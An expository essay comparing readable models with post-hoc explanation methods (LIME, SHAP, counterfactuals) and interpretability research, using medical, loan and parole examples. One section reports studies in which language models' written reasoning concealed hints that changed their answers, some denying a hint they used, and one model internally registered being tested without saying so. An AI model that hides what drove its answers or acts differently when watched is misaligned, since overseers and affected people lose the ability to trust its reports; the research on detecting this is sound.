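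This is a sound argument for looking for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular hospital's data. The assumption of closeness may fail if the outcome depends on complicated combinations of features. The number of cases is also in the denominator of the formula above, so a very large dataset could offset some of the noise and let a complicated model do better. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, suggest running several standard algorithms first. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

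The amount of noise also depends on what people measure. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that a model can predict badly because it has the wrong form or because its inputs contain too little information. A more flexible model helps only with the first problem. If a hospital added heart traces or scans to a table of ages and blood tests, some outcomes that had looked random might become predictable, and a simple model that had matched the best opaque one might no longer match it.

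Rudin's argument does not cover tasks with little noise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a chair, which always shows a chair. Such a task has a right answer, and a complicated neural network can keep getting closer to it. Rudin accepts that these networks dominate image recognition and language, but says they have made little difference to noisy problems. Rudin and colleagues would make readable models the default for many high-stakes decisions. They would allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, for tasks where nobody needs a reason (such as tracing the outline of an organ on a scan), and for cases where building a readable model is impractical.

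The exemption covers only problems with low noise, which rules out some that involve images. An X-ray usually gives a definite answer about whether a bone is broken, but predicting from the same X-ray whether the patient will be alive in five years is much noisier.

Rudin also wants image models to be more readable. One network that Rudin's group helped build identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, recommend similar methods for medicine, partly because simple scoring systems may not be accurate enough on complex data. These methods are readable in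 a looser sense, because a person can see which throat the network matched and how much the match counted, but a neural network still computes the similarity score.

When a Rashomon set is large, a person's score can also depend on which of its models is used. Semenova and colleagues find that good models tend to disagree more about individual cases as noise increases. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in random choices such as their starting weights. Networks with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers in some cases, though a larger set of good models did not always mean more disagreement.

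The same problem can affect readable models. A person refused parole under one three-rule list might have been released under another that was just as accurate. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them or treats people most fairly. That is a good reason to look at many models before choosing one. But the person refused parole can reasonably ask why the court chose that list, and the answer isn't in the list.

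### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models is the pneumonia case that London tried to answer. It comes from a mid-1990s project to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Their AUC was 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and they were ahead by about 0.02 on another.

The project was also testing a program that wrote readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana, who had trained the neural network, recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. Besides getting intensive care, people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner.

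Nobody had seen the neural network treat asthma as lowering risk, but the team assumed it had learned this pattern too, since it had the same data. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining without those patients, but worried about what else it might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also got extra care, the network might judge them safe to send home. The team instead chose a readable model, a logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the weight it gave asthma was easy to change.

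Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with additive models. They had records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each, and 1,542 of the patients had died. They built the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. An additive model with some paired features had the best AUC, 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. In this case, choosing a readable model did not reduce accuracy.

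Like the earlier model, the new one gave lower risks to people with asthma. It did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get more treatment and get it earlier. They had not noticed those other patterns in the 1990s, even though they had chosen a readable model. A readable model helps only if someone looks at the right part and finds it strange, as almost anyone would with the asthma rule.

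The researchers could read what the model had learned, but they needed medical knowledge to interpret it. The asthma term was simply a negative number, with no indication that intensive care was the reason or that the number would be dangerous if hospitals used it to send people home. Caruana (2022) notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under the care that patients normally get. A model even scores better on an accuracy test by predicting that people with asthma survive.

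This is a strong reply to London's view that testing matters more than understanding. The readable rule exposed the problem before anyone was at risk. A trial of the actual decision, which London asks for, might also have exposed it, but perhaps only after doctors had sent some people with asthma home.

Researchers also can't learn from the data how to correct the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), experts gave people with asthma an average risk, which the paper calls a conservative edit because the true risk may be higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a feature that records how intensively doctors treated each patient, so that the model can separate the effect of asthma from the effect of care. According to Caruana, deleting asthma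 from the data before training would not work, because other features that often go with asthma could take over its effect, and the error would be harder to see.

Experts can also edit out a real pattern. The model's predicted risk rises suddenly at about age 86. According to *GAM Changer* (2021), boosted trees and a random forest trained on the same patients contain the same pattern, but it is harder to detect in them. An expert can smooth the curve so that risk rises gradually from 81 to 87, as medical knowledge suggests it should. But Caruana and colleagues think doctors may treat people over 85 differently. If so, smoothing the curve makes the model look more sensible but hides a problem with the care of very old patients. Sensible-looking theories can be wrong, as the surgical theory in favour of radical mastectomy was, so a hospital should test an edited model again before using it.

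### Opaque inputs, unfair rules and the cost of expertise

A person can follow a model's calculation and still not know what its inputs mean. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that it was assumed to be normal. The data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120. The researchers discovered this because the curve for heart rate looked odd, which is a point in favour of readable models.

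Other inputs are harder to check. The pneumonia model uses findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. If a hospital used a neural network to interpret the X-rays, people could see how the additive model used those findings but not how the network reached them. Similarly, a well-known credit dataset released by the scoring company FICO includes an outside estimate of risk as one of its features. The person being scored can check a readable model's result only if its inputs are readable too.

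A readable model can also be unfair. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole scorecard that counted being a "recent immigrant" as a sign of risk. The Florida rules predict that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, including those who have never committed an offence. Rudin replies that people can see such a rule and argue about it, and that the rules could be built without sex as a feature. That reply holds for unfairness that appears in the rules, but Rudin also notes that age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the recidivism data the group has used. A model that never mentions race can therefore still treat racial groups differently, and measuring the difference requires testing the model on many people as well as reading it.

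People may misread a readable model, as London warned. Caruana and colleagues say that their curves show only correlations and would change if someone added or removed a feature, but that it is tempting to treat them as causes. A patient who saw that chest pain lowered their score could draw a dangerous conclusion from an accurate account of the calculation.

The remaining objection is that readable models take skill and time to build. Rudin agrees that a black box is much easier to build when the data are clean and complete, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. One of her collaborators spent months trying to make a scorecard by hand. Rudin answers that when lives or liberty are at stake, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This argument is convincing for a national health service that will use one scorecard on millions of people, but less so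 for a small hospital that would have to hire someone to build its own.

Better software has reduced the work of finding a simple model. Rudin and colleagues describe programs that find every good small decision tree for a set of data, usually within minutes, and let an expert look through them. For one set of criminal justice data, a program displayed the 1,365 best trees. Choosing among them still requires someone who knows the subject well enough.

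Funding simple models is a harder problem. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but a card with four items on it is easy to copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, which might attract universities and charities. Without a buyer willing to do that, many hospitals and banks will keep using opaque models, and their staff will still need a way to explain the results.

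## The case for explaining an opaque model afterwards

A hospital or bank can run a second program to explain an opaque model's results. The opaque model still makes every prediction, so accuracy stays the same, and the doctor or loan officer also gets a short explanation of the score. Many of these programs work with any model, because they only need to send it inputs and record the outputs. A bank could even use one on a model whose supplier keeps the weights secret.

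### How the explanations work

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply for cases similar to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. LIME makes thousands of copies of the patient's record, each with some symptoms removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs and reports the weights. Sneezing and a headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

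Copies that are more like the original count for more. LIME looks for the weighted sum g that uses only a few features and has the lowest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the opaque model's output for it, and π(z) is a number that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Someone has to decide how fast it shrinks, and a different choice can produce different weights.

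Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any one prediction, so they knew which features it should find. It found more than 90% of them. They also applied it to an opaque model that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test posts. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages from elsewhere, the model's accuracy was only 57%, while a version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69%. As in the asthma case, the model's mistake had improved its score on an ordinary accuracy test, and a rough explanation was enough to reveal it.

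Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model's output is highly non-linear even among very similar cases, though LIME can report how well the sum fits. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient may give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this a small problem, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

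SHAP assigns each feature a share of a model's prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model predicts the risk that a loan applicant will default. With no information about the applicant, it predicts 10%, the average for everyone. Given only the applicant's debt, it predicts 30%. Given only a late payment, it predicts 20%, and given both, 60%.

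Together the two features raise the risk by 50 points, but how much each one adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Points from debt | Points from late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 20 | 30 |
| Late payment first | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

SHAP reports the averages, so debt gets 30 points and the late payment gets 20, which add up to the 50-point rise. For any number of features, n, the share of feature i is

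φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

On their own, debt adds 20 points and the late payment adds 10. Another 20 points appear only when an applicant has both, perhaps because people with large debts who have begun to miss payments are in serious financial trouble. SHAP splits those 20 points equally between the two features, so the result doesn't show that they came from the combination.

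Suppose another lender's model predicts 40% from debt alone, 30% from the late payment alone and 60% from both. The two effects add up, and the shares are again 30 and 20. If the late payment were unknown, the first model's prediction would fall from 60% to 30%, but the second model's would fall only to 40%. A loan officer who sees only the shares can't tell the two models apart. Some versions of the software can report interactions separately, but the usual chart of feature scores leaves them out.

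Lundberg and Lee chose this formula because it is the only one of its kind that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get nothing. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's share must not fall. These conditions are reasonable for dividing up a total, but they don't require the shares to show what would happen if someone's debt changed.

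The formula also takes a lot of computing. Epic's second sepsis model has 66 features, which can form about 74 quintillion sets. Fast exact methods exist for some kinds of model, including trees, but other programs have to estimate the shares from a sample. A common shortcut treats the features as unrelated and fills in the unknown ones from other people's records. It might combine one patient's age of 80 with another patient's pregnancy, and the model's output for such a person means very little.

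A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss how such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one in future. A program searches for altered details x′ that

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being the result the person wants

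where x is the person's actual details. Take the applicant with two missed payments and one credit card, who had 50 points when the lender required 60. Having no card would bring the score to 60, and having one missed payment fewer would bring it to 70, so either change would get the loan. Which one the applicant hears about depends on how the developer measures distance. If the bank had recorded one of the missed payments by mistake, an explanation that mentioned only the card would be true, but it would not help the applicant find the error.

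### An account that is not the calculation

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that regulators should not insist on explanations for opaque medical models. Typically, a second algorithm learns to imitate the model's outputs, so its reasons may not be the ones that produced them. A doctor who reads these reasons may feel that the model makes more sense, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

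Rudin has made a similar objection. If an explanation matched the opaque model completely, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model. If it doesn't, it must be wrong somewhere.

This objection is strong against LIME, which substitutes a simpler model for the real one, but weaker against a counterfactual explanation. "You would have got the loan with one fewer card" is a true statement about the lender's model, and the lender can check it by running the model again. SHAP's shares, if calculated exactly, are also correct as averages. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, but people may then infer too much from it. The applicant whose debt got 30 points could easily conclude that paying it off would lower the risk by 30 points.

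Babic and colleagues also raise practical problems. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. After an accident, an investigator who starts from an approximate explanation may look in the wrong place, especially if the system has several opaque parts, each with its own explanation. Doctors also tend to turn partial reasons into a convincing story, and medicine has a long history of such stories about treatments that did not work. Finally, a rule requiring good explanations would favour models that are easy to approximate, which might exclude the most accurate ones for reading images or genetic sequences.

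Their position on diagnosis is close to London's. They would have regulators ask for clinical trials of the riskier devices, and they think accuracy matters more than understanding for a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms. They would also let doctors change the inputs and see how the model responds. But if a hospital used predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want a readable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. After-the-fact explanations have little role in either case.

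### Conflicting explanations

A hospital that does want explanations has to choose a method, and the methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen two methods explain the same prediction in conflicting ways. In one person's example, one explanation counted bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan and another counted it as a reason not to.

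Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For one test, they trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS risk ratings from seven facts about each defendant. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked those facts in broadly opposite orders. Agreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the rankings from two methods that worked pixel by pixel were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

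Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME estimates how the output responds to small changes in one applicant's data, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average, so both can be right even if they rank debt differently. But a loan officer who sees only one list may not know which of these it shows. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who work with machine learning, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of choosing. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that a dishonest developer can produce explanations that mislead an auditor.

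Nobody knows the correct ranking of features by importance in real data, so Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, made artificial data from known formulas. When the effects of the features simply added up, the average correlation with the correct ranking was 0.64 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. When the outcome depended on features multiplied together, it fell to 0.47 for SHAP and 0.23 for LIME. Katakam was proposing a rival method, which scored 0.53 in this second test. The correct rankings came from the formulas, not from the neural network that the methods were explaining, so some of the errors may have come from the network rather than the methods.

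A person can also get different reasons from two models that make the same prediction. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested this on 24 public datasets, which cover diabetes, heart disease, credit applications and COMPAS, but also spam, mushrooms and tic-tac-toe. Thackshanaramana trained four models made of decision trees and one logistic regression on each dataset, then used SHAP to rank the features in the test cases where all five models made the same prediction (68% on average). The correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons.

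The average correlation depended heavily on the kind of model. It was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated as high risk, the top factor was prior convictions in one of the tree models and age in the logistic regression. Substantial disagreement also varied between datasets, occurring in 12% of comparisons for a set of banknotes with four features and in 61% for a set of business documents with 856.

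The logistic regression was slightly less accurate than the tree models, averaging 79% against their 82% or 83%. The gap in agreement also shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 when Thackshanaramana repeated the test with LIME on five of the datasets, so part of the gap may be specific to SHAP.

The explanations in the study may still have been faithful, because the two kinds of model calculate risk differently and one may have relied on convictions and the other on age. A defendant who hears "your age" may have an accurate account of the court's model, but age isn't the only good reason for the prediction, and the court would have given a different reason if it had bought different software. Readable models have the same problem, as the two equally accurate parole lists show.

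### What feature scores cannot guarantee

Better software will not remove all of these difficulties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods with two properties. First, the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

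A model with debt as its only feature might predict a 30% risk for someone who owes £20,000, when its average prediction is 10%. The scores must add up to the difference between the two, so debt gets 20 points. It would get the same score whether the predicted risk was rising, flat or falling as debt passed £20,000, as long as the average stayed at 10%. The average can always stay there, because the predictions for people who owe very different amounts can offset any change near £20,000.

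The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses only the scores to judge whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output or lower it. For the models that are hardest to judge,

chance of recognising a rise + chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1

Tossing a coin does just as well, since it has a chance of 0.5 in each case.

The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that the average includes some cases outside the small range the person is asking about, which is almost always true. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to follow the pattern in question inside that range and bend in another direction outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but a plain weighted sum can't, and people can work out the direction of the effect from its scores.

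Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, because a bank may not need a guarantee that covers the hardest possible models. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which way the output would move if a feature increased, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

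Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. In their example, a program checks whether any of ten features can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs of the model on altered cases, it would find a real effect over 90% of the time and never report a false one, provided that the output doesn't change too abruptly. A search for a counterfactual explanation also tests the model directly, so it can be right about the effect of a change when a feature score would mislead.

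Overlapping features cause another problem, this time for rankings of what matters to a model in general. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. In boosted trees, the first tree may pick either one, more or less by chance, and later trees then find little left for the other to explain. If the two features are equally useful and have a correlation of ρ, the one that came first ends up looking more important by a factor of about

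1 / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.8, that is a factor of 2.8. If the bank retrains the model from a different random starting point, the order may reverse.

Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be true to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio, the ranking has to change between them to be true to both. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. But Thackshanaramana found no change after retraining one type of boosted tree on the same data, so the problem probably depends on how much randomness the developer allows in training.

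Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the scores and report a tie between features that are equally useful. This reduces reversals to below 1%. It would suit a regulator who wants to know which features matter for a type of model, but a bank uses one particular model to refuse an applicant, and the average of 25 doesn't describe that model.

### The defence of approximate explanations

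Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model but argue that they are still useful. Scientists learn a lot from idealised models and thought experiments that are literally false. Doctors also rely on colleagues whose stated reasons don't match the mental process behind their judgements.

One benefit they claim is functional understanding, the ability to predict how a model's output would respond to different inputs without knowing how it works inside. This helps a doctor judge how much weight to give a score. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's predictions of this kind.

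But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can't guarantee this ability for flexible models in general. The two findings are compatible, because the theorem doesn't rule out success with a particular model. A hospital would still have to test whether explanations of its own model help its doctors, since nobody can tell from the explanations themselves.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations help doctors justify what they do. They agree with critics that knowing why a model produced an output doesn't show that the output is right, but say that a doctor can combine an explanation with other evidence, such as the model's test results, the data it learned from and what its designers did to prevent bias. Suppose the explanation for a sepsis alert gives most weight to a fast heart rate. If the patient has just climbed the stairs, the doctor has a good reason to wait ten minutes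 and measure it again. The explanation doesn't have to be exact, because the doctor can check the heart rate and examine the patient.

An explanation has to be more accurate when someone will act on the reason it gives. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who turns down a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to say no, but finding more money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, if an unfaithful explanation attributes a loan refusal to a debt, an applicant who pays off the debt may be refused again.

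Hatherley and colleagues also concede that explanations are no "silver bullet". Explanations can't reliably reveal that a model depends on an irrelevant pattern, so LIME's success with the word "Posting" may not carry over to flaws that are harder to recognise. They can also be biased or encourage people to trust a model too much, and experiments on whether they help people catch errors have had mixed results. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations have the same faults and that hospitals can limit the damage, for example by showing several explanations or by making doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's. They also call for close monitoring of models in use.

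Their defence is most convincing when it's applied to people who can check the lead an explanation gives them, such as a developer looking for faults or a doctor with the patient in the room. Babic and colleagues similarly allow that researchers can use approximate explanations to suggest hypotheses for testing. When someone is refused a loan or a dialysis machine, the defence doesn't justify giving them a SHAP chart as the reason.

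In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) accept that explanation tools help developers find faults, but argue that a simplified stand-in for an opaque model either misrepresents the model or is not known to represent it accurately. They instead want experts to verify what models produce and researchers to study how the network itself works.

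## The case for opening the network or checking its output

People who want to study how networks work, or to check their output, tend to think the choice between an opaque model and a simple one is temporary or false. Some expect to understand neural networks well enough that they stop being black boxes. Others want to build large models whose answers people can trace, or to write explicit rules that check a network's answers or replace the network.

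### Features and circuits

Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because most of their units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) explains that this property, which researchers call superposition, lets a network express more concepts than it has neurons. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

Suppose a network that screens loan applicants has two neurons. It represents debt by turning on the first, youth by turning on the second, and fraud by turning on both. When both are on, the applicant may be young and in debt, or the network may have detected fraud.

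A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle these concepts. It rewrites the activity of the neurons as a sum of a few patterns from a long list, and training makes the following as small as possible:

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

Here h is the list of activity levels, dᵢ is a pattern across the neurons, aᵢ is the strength of that pattern and λ sets the penalty for using patterns. If both neurons are on, the fraud pattern alone incurs a smaller penalty than the debt and youth patterns together, so the method selects fraud. This is usually a good guess if few concepts are active at once, but it would be wrong about an applicant who was young and in debt but not committing fraud.

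Researchers also call these patterns features, although they are inside the network, unlike inputs such as age or debt. Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects the output.

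A circuit is a group of features that act on one another. If someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin. An investigator who could trace a loan decision in this way might find out whether an applicant's postcode had activated a feature for ethnicity. But by 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

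Amodei argues that opacity keeps AI out of some work. In mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation, he calls it "literally a legal blocker". That may be true of a network nobody can explain, but a traced circuit isn't necessarily the kind of reason the law requires. A lender that found 400 features behind a refusal would still have to turn them into an explanation the applicant could use. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interpretability, which Amodei says it will try to sell to industries that need explanations.

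His company aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, a less ambitious goal than understanding every calculation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but by late 2026 favoured work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. This work includes finding the causes of bad behaviour and catching it while a model is in use. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025).

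These changes don't show that full understanding is impossible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, even argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for a well-known image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to researchers, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in very large models too. Even if researchers understood each neuron, they would still have to follow how the neurons combine in one decision.

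### Written reasoning

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor or a benefits officer can read this text without special tools, so if it accurately reflected how the model reached its answer, there would be less need to study the model's internal neurons.

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that, say, an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the expert. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

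Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, hints influenced 10,276 answers. The least faithful model acknowledged 39.7% of the hints that influenced its answers, and the most faithful acknowledged 89.9%. The differences depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of judging whether a text acknowledged a hint gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using the hint to answer it.

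People who see only the final answer may learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their answers. A keyword count is crude, since the word "expert" can appear in a text that doesn't disclose that the expert's opinion determined the answer. But the gap is large enough to be a problem for anyone who plans to show people only the answer.

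These experiments used exam questions, but something similar could happen in a benefits office. A claimant's file might contain an old note from a caseworker who suspected fraud. A language model could reject the claim because of that note but write a plausible explanation based on income, and the claimant would then spend the appeal arguing about income instead of the suspected fraud.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation. On other tasks, models may keep writing long after the answer is fixed. Newer models may also need the writing less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that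 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic therefore also looks inside models for information missing from their written output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its written output didn't mention it.

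The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Developers can do the same during an audit, but a loan officer with one description and no way to check it would be hardly better off than with a SHAP chart.

### Readability from the start

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that networks are hard to explain because developers train them only to predict. Their company, Guide Labs, made explanations part of the training of Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion adjustable numbers. It learned from 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

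Input attribution, one of three kinds of attribution available for any passage Steerling produces, estimates how much each word in the prompt mattered by comparing the output with what the model would produce if the word were missing. SHAP can go wrong in such comparisons by feeding a model impossible cases, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. Steerling was trained to predict text by filling in blanks, so a blank in place of a word is a normal input. However, the scores come from Integrated Gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues found to be little better than guessing at predicting how a network responds to changes.

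Concept attribution is more exact. Madsen and colleagues first built a program that labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "formal tone". Steerling then makes its predictions through a layer of concepts. The score for each possible next word is

score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

Suppose the word "refuse" gets 2 points from "missed payments", 1 from "high debt" and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 3.5. If someone removes "missed payments" from this layer, the score falls to 1.5. This result is exact because the model adds these points to get the score, whereas LIME can only estimate such an effect.

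The third kind, training data attribution, finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues stress that this resemblance doesn't show that a passage caused the output. For example, a passage about a similar loan might have had no influence on the answer.

The concept layer reduced performance only modestly. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the loss did not grow with scale. The layer takes up 4% of Steerling's adjustable numbers and would take up less than 1% in the largest models. All four measures of readability improved as the models grew. These results are evidence against the idea that bigger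 models must be harder to understand, although Steerling is far smaller than the strongest models.

The model's guarantee is narrower than the word "interpretable" suggests. Madsen and colleagues describe it as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", not a claim about every neuron. An ordinary opaque network below the concept layer estimates how strongly each concept is present. Someone could therefore see that the concept "suspected fraud" led to a refusal without learning why the network rated that concept highly.

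The concepts may also be unclear. On average, about 88% of the score passes through the concept layer, but this figure includes concepts that the model formed without a label from the training data. A label can be incomplete too. In one of the paper's examples, a concept called "sports" carries hidden information about gender, so its name would be misleading even though its number was right. In a loan decision, "unstable income" could have the same problem, and the lender would have to test the model on many applicants to find it. Steerling is less readable than a scorecard because a person can follow only the last step of its calculation.

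### Rules in place of a network

Early AI researchers avoided the problem by writing the rules themselves. A program might contain the rule "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, do not prescribe amoxicillin", and anyone could see when it applied. Researchers call this symbolic AI, because each symbol stands for a definite concept.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024), in *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, want to revive symbolic AI and name four problems that have held it back. Most mathematical models don't show how the parts of a system act on one another. Everyday words are too vague for automatic reasoning. There is no agreed set of basic concepts that applies to every subject. The number of possibilities also grows too fast to search, since 60 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a quintillion ways.

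The proposed solution is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. In a simple model of a meadow, each cell could be bare ground, grass A or grass B. Under one rule, bare ground next to grass A might become grass A at the next step. Each cell depends only on its neighbours, so the program can update the whole meadow without searching through every possible future. The same starting grid always leads to the same result, and a person can use the rules to trace how any cell reached its state.

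The Kalmykovs take their rules from a general theory of the subject. They have used the method to test hypotheses about how species compete, and they see this as a precedent for a general-purpose AI. They also hope such systems will eventually check the decisions of neural networks automatically, during and after training.

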